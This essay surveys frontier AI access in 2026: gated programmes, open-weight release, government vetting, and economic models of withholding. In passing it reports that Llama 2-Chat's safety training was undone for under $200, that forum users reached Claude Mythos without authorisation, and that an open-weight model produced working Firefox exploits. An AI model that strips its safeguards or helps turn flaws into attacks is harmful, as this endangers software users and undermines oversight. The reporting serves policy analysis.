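# Who gets access to frontier AI, and when: closed development, regulation and the record of earlier technologies

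## What access to frontier AI means and who has it in late 2026

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. Only a few companies build such models, and most of them, including the American firms Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the model itself and sell access to it over the internet. New models therefore reach people at different times and in different forms. An engineer at the company may use a model long before any customer does, customers may get a version that refuses certain work, and the company never releases some models. Developers alone made these decisions until 2026, when the US government began to make some of them too.

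Writers differ on whether the frontier includes models that companies keep for their own staff. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a history of OpenAI's models, defines a frontier model as one of the most capable that the public can currently use. By that definition, a subscriber to the best public model always has frontier access, even if a company has a stronger model that only its staff can use.

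### Weights, hosted services and open-weight models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. To run the model, a computer converts some text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a long series of steps, and produces the next fragment of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Anyone who has the file and a big enough computer can run the model without anyone else knowing.

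Most frontier developers keep their models' weights on computers they own or rent and offer a hosted service. Users send text through an app or an API (application programming interface, a channel by which one program sends requests to another) and receive only the answer. A model whose weights stay with the developer is called a closed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the procedure that turns the user's text into an answer as hidden. It may involve several models, plus steps that alter the text before and after a model processes it, so a customer cannot be sure what produced the answer.

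The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights. The same paper also calls for the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the model's design, and enough code to run it. Open weights still fall short of full openness. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, treats openness as a spectrum on which one developer may publish code but not the weights, while another may publish weights with thin documentation and a licence that restricts who may use them.

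The weights file matters so much because a company that keeps it and hosts the model can still control the model after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to risk, notes that a host can monitor how people use the model, cap their usage, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy, and its new owner can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on. The paper opposes open weights at the frontier for this reason, but it acknowledges that they bring real benefits below the frontier, including private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages and less dependence on a few suppliers.

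### Six levels of access

A developer's own staff get access to its frontier models first. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using a research version of the company's model Claude that nobody outside could use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described models at both firms as far more powerful than anything on sale, and a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are unnamed, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. The proof, however, is public, so outsiders can benefit from the internal model's work by reading it, although they did not get to choose the problem.

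Another level of access is for testing a model, and it does little for anyone who wants to put the model to work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend. The evaluators work on site in a secure environment, under rules about scope, conflicts of interest and publication. Government reviewers also belong at this level, since Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary arrangement under which US officials see the strongest models before release.

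Trusted partners are organisations that a developer, or lately a government, selects to use a model in their work before general release. Some keep a less restricted version afterwards. Anthropic's current model for vetted users is Claude Mythos 5.2. Security teams apply for it through a Cyber Verification Program, and biologists can seek advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, adds that Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly sold Fable 5.2, without Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and that it is not available to organisations doing general software work. This kind of gated access goes back to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of April 2026. Developers do not always decide alone who gets access.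 In June, the US government let vetted defenders regain access to an earlier Mythos while the public version stayed under restriction, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*.

Paying users get the version with safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 on its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, and to developers through its API. OpenAI's counterpart, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on 17 November 2026 to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users of ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, and through the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

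Neither list of plans includes a free one. Even GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, went to the same paid plans in those two products. Free users do have some access to AI. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) noted in early 2025 that most popular models came with some limited free use through a web page or app, and ChatGPT's free accounts are the familiar example. But using a free account gives a poor idea of what the best models can do.

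People who download open weights come last. On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, some months behind the closed frontier. The model is still capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, describes an experiment with Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn these fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

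These levels are ordered from earliest access to latest, and ranking them by how much control users have would change the order. Someone running GLM-5.3 on a private machine has an older capability than a Fable subscriber, but no company can switch off or change their copy of the model.

### Permission, price, an undiminished version, and the means to use it

Permission is only one of the things people need to use a model. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a developer makes a component available) from access (whether people can in practice do anything with it). They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (software and interfaces) and utility (qualities such as the languages a model handles). To examine who waits for access, it is easier to regroup these into four conditions that must all hold at once.

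Permission is the one that gets the headlines, and it is what separates Mythos from Fable. Price does not separate them, since both cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.)

Price also affects who can use which model. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, the same as Fable, while Sol costs $2 and $10 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). A job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 would therefore cost $24 on Astra or Fable, before any discount for text the model has already processed, and $6 on Sol. That difference is negligible for a bank but matters to a school that wants a thousand such jobs a month. Willison's own test, a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, cost about 89 cents on Astra at its highest effort setting and about 2.4 cents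 on Sol at a lower one.

Access through subscriptions also depends on price. In July 2026 Anthropic included Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans, at about half the standard usage limits, while customers on the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to buy usage credits after using a one-time $100 credit, according to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026). Some newer models do cost less than the ones they replaced. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1 did, and Astra costs a fifth less than its predecessor.

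It is harder to check from outside whether a customer has an undiminished version. When Fable 5.2's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, most Claude applications pass it to an older, weaker model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). How much a customer loses depends on the work. Anthropic reports nearly equal scores for Fable (74.6%) and Mythos (75.3%) on a benchmark of scientific tasks. But for two cybersecurity tests and one in protein design, the Fable 5.2 column of the same table shows Mythos scores, a level of performance that an ordinary subscriber cannot buy. Astra has similar limits. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the model's stricter safeguards may interfere with some vulnerability research and security testing. Afridi and colleagues argue more generally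 that routing, tool access and safety tuning have become part of the working system, so two people using "the same model" may not be using the same thing. A version can also be diminished without anyone restricting it, as when a model is poor at Yoruba and the user works in that language.

Skill and equipment matter most for people using open weights, who need almost no permission. Solaiman and colleagues estimated the hardware needed to run the leading open models of early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $25,000, for a total of about $200,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200 chips, at about $256,000. Those figures are old now, and renting machines by the hour is often easier, but few people can afford to buy such hardware, even though the models are free to download.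 Hosted services remove the need for it, and a good chat interface removes much of the need for technical skill, though Solaiman and colleagues point out that this helps malicious users too.

### The access lag

The time a group waits is its access lag: the time between the first use of a capability by anyone and the date that group can use an equal one. In symbols, the lag for group *g* and capability *c* is

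L(g, c) = T(g, c) − T₀(c),

where T₀(c) is the date of first use anywhere and T(g, c) is the first date on which all four conditions hold for the group. The definition says "an equal one" because people often stop waiting when a substitute turns up, meaning another model or route that gives them a comparable capability. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards. Customers never got that model, but if GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable, their wait for what it could do ended on 17 November.

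The lag between one group of customers and the next can be very short. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, only enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform could use GPT-6 Astra when it began to roll out on 3 September 2026, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, apologised to the subscribers left waiting. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that business customers and those on the $100 and $200 a month Pro plans started to get it a day later. The full lag for these customers runs from the day somebody inside OpenAI first used the capability, but developers rarely publish that date. Comparisons between released models also leave out this period of internal use.

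An invented example shows why a single number can't describe access. Suppose a company's staff start using a new model on 1 January, and it is better than any earlier model at reviewing contracts and finding software flaws. Outside evaluators get it on 1 February, vetted security teams on 1 March, and paying users on 1 May, with flaw-finding blocked for paying users. On 1 November the company gives free users a smaller model that is just as good at reviewing contracts, with the same block. A rival's open-weight model matches the original model at reviewing contracts on 1 September and at finding flaws on 1 December.

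| Group | Lag for reviewing contracts | Lag for finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | none | none |
| Outside evaluators | 1 month | 1 month |
| Vetted security teams | 2 months | 2 months |
| Paying users | 4 months | 11 months, if they can run the open-weight model |
| Free users with no hardware of their own | 10 months | still waiting at the year's end |
| People who run open weights | 8 months | 11 months |

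The delay is four months for a lawyer with a subscription, but eleven months for a small firm with the same subscription that wants to secure its own website. Even then, the firm must be able to pay for the machines. Whatever the first company does, the block on flaw-finding stops working on 1 December against anyone who has the hardware, including the criminals it was meant to stop.

We therefore need evidence on who waits and for which capabilities, how long they wait, counting from first use, and what harm the wait does or prevents. It can do both, because the same eleven months delay both the firm securing its website and the people trying to break into it.

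## The arguments for gated access, government selection and open release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that only selected organisations could use it. Most of the arguments about who should get such a model predate the announcement, but it forced people to say what they would do in practice. Some would let developers decide who gets access, and some would let governments decide. Others want the weights published, or think the capability will spread whatever anyone decides. Countries without a frontier developer worry mainly about not getting access.

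### Developers choose, and defenders go first

A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who want to fix them and the people who want to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that the people who maintain important software should get a head start on repairing it, because other developers will soon have equally capable models and some may not deploy them safely. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers and described the flaw publicly only after they had patched it.

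Academics made a version of this argument before Mythos. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts that Shevlane proposed "structured access" in 2022, in which a developer keeps the model and offers its capabilities through an interface it controls. A year later, Seger and colleagues recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models.

OpenAI accepts the head start but is less comfortable choosing who gets it. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers identity checks and objective criteria, which it wants to automate, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals. But it gave its most permissive model of the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

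Anthropic also describes its restrictions on access as temporary. It wants to release Mythos-level models widely once it has safeguards that block misuse, and it suggests that an independent body might eventually run the security work. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Anthropic had admitted or invited about 200 organisations by then, at most roughly one in a thousand of that number.

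Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that gated access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and draws money and attention away from fixing insecure systems. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Anthropic agrees with part of the criticism. Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and the company said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. A head start therefore helps only to the extent that people patch flaws during it. Gated access also has to keep unauthorised users out, and thezvi noted in *AI #165* that users from an online forum had got into Mythos without authorisation.

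### Governments decide

The case for government control is that software able to break into banks and power grids is a matter of national security, and that nobody elected the companies that make it. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on preparing governments for transformative AI also carried by the legal research institute LawAI, lists among its assumptions that such a technology "will inevitably require some degree of government oversight". Letting officials choose a company's customers would go much further than "some degree" of oversight.

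Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for stronger measures in a June 2026 essay quoted by Public TV, an Indian news outlet. Comparing frontier models to airplanes, he wanted outside testers to examine every model above a certain computing threshold for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and he wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe ones. Such a rule would cover whether a model is safe to sell, but not who gets it first. Some US officials favoured a system that gave the government first access without blocking commercial release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), which relied on the New York Times.

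Supporters also disagree about which part of government should act. The Civitas Institute wants Congress to pass a law making vetting mandatory, and rejects the idea that the president is entitled to step in if Congress fails to legislate.

Critics expect an AI agency to cause delays. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, said it would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers and are famous for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line while China adopted no such constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that some Chinese AI rules are stricter than American ones. The restaurant comparison is a good answer to the fear that regulation kills competition, but it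 doesn't answer the concern about delay well because, unlike a new restaurant, a model can become obsolete while it waits for approval.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on grounds of liberty in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. An act of Congress would fix only the last of these problems. They also ask supporters of control how far they would go, such as whether they would ban open weights, require approval for each release, or restrict where researchers may travel. They object much less to voluntary testing before release, which they accept could give defenders time to prepare.

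### Developers publish the weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, argues the opposite. Its signatories say that a few closed models create a few points of failure, which attackers can breach and outsiders can't inspect. They add that open weights give defenders tools comparable to the attackers' and let users run models privately, adapt them and choose a supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the commercial argument that a closed developer will build only so many harnesses (software built around a model to fit it to a job, such as Claude Code for programming), while anyone can build one for an open model.

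The letter asks policymakers to avoid premature restrictions, to give startups and researchers more computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. It also defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique that the law should distinguish from theft.

The main objection to open release is that publication is permanent. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would make openness depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Removing a downloaded model's safeguards can also be very cheap. MAIAM cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model therefore reveals little about the altered copies that people will use.

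The signatories accept that open weights carry this risk, but argue that closed models fail too and that more problems are found when more people can look for them. The second point is plausible for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it. Amodei doubts that it holds for biology. In a reply Anthropic published three days after the letter, he worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing before release to settle the question for both open and closed models.

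Another objection is that open weights do less for equality than their supporters hope. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argued that open weights are not enough to ensure democratisation, innovation or accountability. Amodei similarly argues that someone still has to pay for the computers. The letter's request for public computing power suggests that its signatories know this.

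### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their own benefit. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, the dispute began after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a talk, and Amodei responded with a long statement that included a promise to support startups.

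Sacks's argument is that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. Suppose a required safety test costs $5 million. That is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at a reported $65 billion in August 2026, but half the annual revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million.

Amodei answers, according to Kahn, that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of those rules exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to cutting-edge models. In the example, the startup would pay nothing. That is a good reply for small companies, but the exemptions don't help a challenger that is about to reach the frontier, because it loses them just as it starts to compete. They also don't help a developer of powerful open-weight models if regulators demand safeguards that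 users cannot remove, because it may be that nobody can provide them.

The July letter renewed the dispute. Days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning officials about powerful open weights, and noted that closed-model companies stand to gain from such scrutiny. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) identified Anthropic as the only frontier developer to refuse. Signing did not oblige OpenAI to publish anything, and the company still depends on selling access to closed models.

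Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open weights, and said that banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies without stopping criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* called Anthropic's refusal inconsistent, because the company had made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the US government shut off its strongest model.

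Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings are insincere. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI. Both sides already believed that Anthropic talks about danger more, and the count doesn't measure sincerity. Critics in the same article say the warnings helped bring about the June restrictions. If so, they helped take the company's best product off the market, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to capture the regulator. The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and several signatories rent out computers. A proposed rule is better judged by its text, including whom it exempts, than by anyone's motives.

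### Restriction buys a few months

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of this argument overrates control. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues against "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits who can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear controls work, to the extent they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent material. Many organisations know how to train a capable model, the cost keeps falling, and a criminal can ignore a licensing law. The restrictions would have to become harsher each year to keep working. Meanwhile, everyone would rely on a few models and on the restrictions holding, so one leak of the weights could do great damage. Just Security similarly says that export controls may gain time but cannot determine who leads.

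They propose building resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from attacks. For software, that means paying people to report flaws and giving schools, hospitals and small agencies AI tools to test their own systems. For biology, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, is not persuaded on the risks, because he thinks AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect. In his view, this makes past technologies a poor guide and may justify keeping some products off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a restriction lasting months makes preparation more urgent. But they admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. This is a serious weakness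 in their position, because one company can restrict access in a day, and that may protect people more than a better defence that is never built.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the two Princeton authors' claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Their case against restriction doesn't depend on that claim, because an attacker can use a model without the organisational changes that slow adoption by businesses. They also acknowledge that wide availability, though it helps society cope with ordinary misuse, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

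### Countries that could be cut off

It makes little difference to a government in London or Seoul whether a company or an American official controls access. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects access to frontier models to become scarce for three reasons that reinforce one another. First, developers will hold back dangerous capabilities and restrict customers who might distil their models. Second, they lack the chips to serve everyone, and each additional user costs a lot to serve, whereas another copy of Microsoft Word costs little to supply. Third, the US government may use its control over releases as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes. Intelligence agencies might also want to delay a model that would reveal flaws they are secretly exploiting.

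Leicht argues that old capabilities get cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive, in answer to the usual response that AI gets cheaper every year. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are exceptions because both cost less per token than their predecessors, but a low price doesn't help customers who can't get permission to use a model.

Leicht wants allied countries to offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. If a company broke the guarantee, the country could cut the power and leave the data centre idle. If Washington ordered the company to break it, that would anger American investors. The country could still lose access during the dispute, and Leicht accepts that it would need its own fallback. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports that since the restrictions in June the British government has been assessing what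 losing American models would cost.

### Admission rules, tiers and public computers

Several proposals accept some gatekeeping and try to make it fairer. MAIAM, by Toh and Jain, has the most detailed scheme. Tier 1 covers models for learning, with open weights and anonymous use. Tier 2 covers research and business models, whose users register and accept monitoring that tightens with capability. Tier 3 is the frontier, open only to vetted organisations, with full records of use. An assessor rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

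T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}.

A hypothetical maths tutor for schools might rate 1 on field and declared use and 2 on capability. If it can also act for days without supervision and spend money, it may rate 3 on autonomy, which puts the whole system in Tier 3 even if it is labelled educational. The scheme scores breadth of access, X, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). X must not exceed a limit, B(C, A, D, S), which falls as the risks rise and increases with demonstrated safety. Toh and Jain give no numerical values for B, so two regulators could follow the model faithfully and set very different limits.

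They would have independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, certify the tiers. They concede that restricting access concentrates capability and that some developers will publish their models' weights anyway.

Published admission criteria already exist in one field, security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access. An individual with government identification can apply for the lowest, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A small testing firm that wants the middle level and has no recognised accreditation must show, among other things, that it has been registered for a year and employs two certified testers. For the highest level, which covers tests on systems such as power grids, the US government takes part in the review, and Anthropic sets no deadline. Applicants can see what they have to prove, but Anthropic writes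 the rules, judges the applications and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, which helps if a document was missing, but an applicant who thinks the judgement was wrong needs an appeal to an outsider.

Subsidised public computing capacity can let a university run an open-weight model that it could not otherwise afford, but it doesn't give the university access to Mythos.

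### The facts in dispute

The two sides' estimates of the lag differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor put the gap between the frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. The Stimson Center cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail by six to nine months, and Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports that even sceptics rated Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, about level with the best public models from early that year. People disagree more about how useful a half-year delay is, since it may be long enough to patch a browser but is far too short to prepare for a pandemic.

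Gated access also does little if the people it excludes have a substitute. Tom's Hardware reports that the security company AISLE got open models to detect many of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos. That weakens the claim that Mythos was unique, although detecting a flaw that has already been announced is easier than discovering it. If criminals have a good substitute and small defenders lack the skill to use it, gated access mainly delays the defenders.

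Whether gatekeepers choose well depends on whom they are trying to protect. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by that measure favours the makers of widely used software, whose fixes also protect customers who never use the model. A school with an old server and nobody to install the fixes benefits much less.

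People also disagree about whether early use gives a lasting advantage. Anthropic hopes it will give defenders a permanent one. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it many unusual inputs until it fails. Anyone could download them, but defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Leicht thinks companies will need the best model to keep up with their rivals, so a firm that has to wait six months could lose its customers. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, the firm would have spent much of that time working out how to use the model anyway.

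## Economic models of why developers withhold and whom it delays

Both sides of that debate accuse each other of commercial motives. A developer does have commercial reasons to withhold a model even when nobody could misuse it, and other commercial reasons to release one too early. Economists have studied some of these reasons since long before AI. Newer economic models deal with which people outside the company end up waiting when it withholds something dangerous.

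### Selling a worse version on purpose

Software costs a lot to create and very little to copy, so its price depends mostly on what customers will pay. A seller would like to charge a bank more than a student, but often can't tell them apart. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) explained that the usual solution is to sell a good version at a high price and a worse one at a low price, and let customers choose. IBM's LaserPrinter E, for example, was its standard printer with an added chip that slowed it from ten pages a minute to five. Sellers can also delay the cheaper version. Publishers bring out the hardback months before the paperback, and a financial service in the 1990s charged $8.95 a month for share prices that were 20 minutes old and $50 for live ones.

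*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) showed that selling a deliberately weakened version alongside the full one can leave everyone better off. In an invented example, 20 firms would each pay $1,000 a month for an AI model and 80 individuals would each pay $100. With only one version, the seller does best by charging $1,000 and selling only to firms, which brings in $20,000. Suppose it also offers a weaker version for $80, which is worth $80 to an individual and $200 to a firm. Firms would gain $120 each by buying the weaker version, so the seller has to cut the price of the full version to $880 to stop them from switching. Revenue still rises to $24,000, each firm saves $120, and the individuals get a model they otherwise wouldn't have.

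This works because the weaker version is much less attractive to firms than to individuals. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, found the exact condition. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full version, w(v) what the same customer would pay for the weaker one, and c the cost of supplying either. Selling both is profitable if

(w(v) − c) / (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for a single version. In the example c is zero, and the ratio is 0.8 for individuals and 0.2 for firms. If firms also valued the weaker version at 80% of the full one, the seller would have to cut the full price to $280, and offering both would bring in only $12,000.

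Versioning can also do harm. If the seller in the example would otherwise have sold the full model to everyone for $100, each firm now pays $780 more for the same model, while the individuals pay a little less for a worse one. Varian judges versioning by whether it reaches customers who would otherwise have gone unserved.

The theory fits some of what AI companies sell. Anthropic's decision to leave Fable 5 out of its cheaper plans is one example, and OpenAI's Sol may be another, although it may simply cost less to run. The theory doesn't explain the split between Mythos and Fable. A company that had weakened Fable to make banks pay more for Mythos would charge more for Mythos, but the two models have the same price per token.

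### Reasons to keep the best model in-house

Hosted AI doesn't fit Varian's assumption that serving one more customer costs almost nothing, because every answer takes up computer chips. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* quotes the analyst Doug O'Laughlin as saying that "marginal costs now exist again". The cost of serving a customer includes whatever else the company could have done with those chips, which at an AI company may be research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's stock market filing as a plan to use its models to build better ones, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

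Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects research to take a growing share of these chips. Releasing a model slows work on the next one, because the company has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for jobs such as making slides. A company may also think it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models, and it may fear that releasing models that replace more workers will provoke the government. Patel worries that the leading companies will stop releasing anything close to their best models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. This is consistent with Patel's prediction,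 but safety concerns would explain it equally well.

*Model access for third parties* points out that a longer gap would also matter more if progress speeds up. For example, a three-month wait leaves people three units behind if models improve by one unit a month, but six units behind if models improve by two.

Developers also worry about customers who copy their models. Variant's *License to Distill* quotes Anthropic's complaint that competitors can use distillation to acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". *Release tension*, an article about the April 2026 launches, lists protection against distillation first among the private gains from staggered release. *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* predicts that companies will put their best models into their APIs later, partly to avoid distillation and partly to save computing power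 for customers who pay more. Vetting customers to keep out hackers also keeps out distillers, so outsiders can't tell a developer's motive from the policy alone.

Legal risk is another reason to wait. Models increasingly act on users' behalf, so a failure can do more damage. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* warned investors that this could lead to legal liability and slower deployments.

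However, delaying a release is expensive. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the AI policy writer Dean W. Ball argues that developers make their margins in the few months after a release, before competitors catch up. If competitors will catch up in 20 weeks whether or not the developer waits, a five-week delay removes a quarter of the most profitable period. A company with a long lead therefore loses less by waiting than one with rivals just behind it.

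### When the developer's choice is bad for everyone else

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the developer's payoff from a release policy r as

U(r) = π(r) − χJ(r),

where π is profit, J is the total harm that follows, and χ is the share of that harm which the developer itself bears. The formula leaves out the rest of the harm, and any benefit to other people that the developer can't charge for. As a result the developer may withhold too much or release too much.

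Suppose that publishing a model's weights would cost its developer $3 billion in lost sales, bring other people $5 billion in benefits and cause $1 billion of harm. Society would gain $1 billion, but the developer would keep the model closed. Now suppose that publishing would raise the developer's profit by $1 billion, because more people would use its cloud service, but would cause $3 billion of harm and bring no other benefit. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it gains $0.7 billion by publishing, and society loses $2 billion.

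Some companies have duties beyond profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. This duty should raise Commey's χ above the level the courts would impose. It is hard to tell by how much, because the company decides how to strike the balance.

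The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators generally keep only a small share of the benefits they create, and competition from open-weight models can shrink that share further. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that as open-weight models moved closer to the frontier, software developers who use AI models gained the equivalent of 18% or 49% of annual paid revenue, depending on the method. The same change widened the gap between what society gains from a closed model and what its owner earns.

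*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a developer that chooses how open to be. In one setting, forcing the developer to be fully open raised welfare, defined as profits plus the gains to consumers, from about 60 to 194 in arbitrary units. Leaving misuse out of the model biases this result heavily towards openness.

Patel's remedy is to bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build the next one, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills something similar: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But public release carries an additional danger, because some members of the public, unlike the company's own researchers, would try to trick the model into designing a weapon.

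### Who waits for a substitute

Commey's paper is mostly about the people outside a laboratory that has built an AI model. The model can help both attackers and defenders. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, will look for another route if the laboratory turns them away. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

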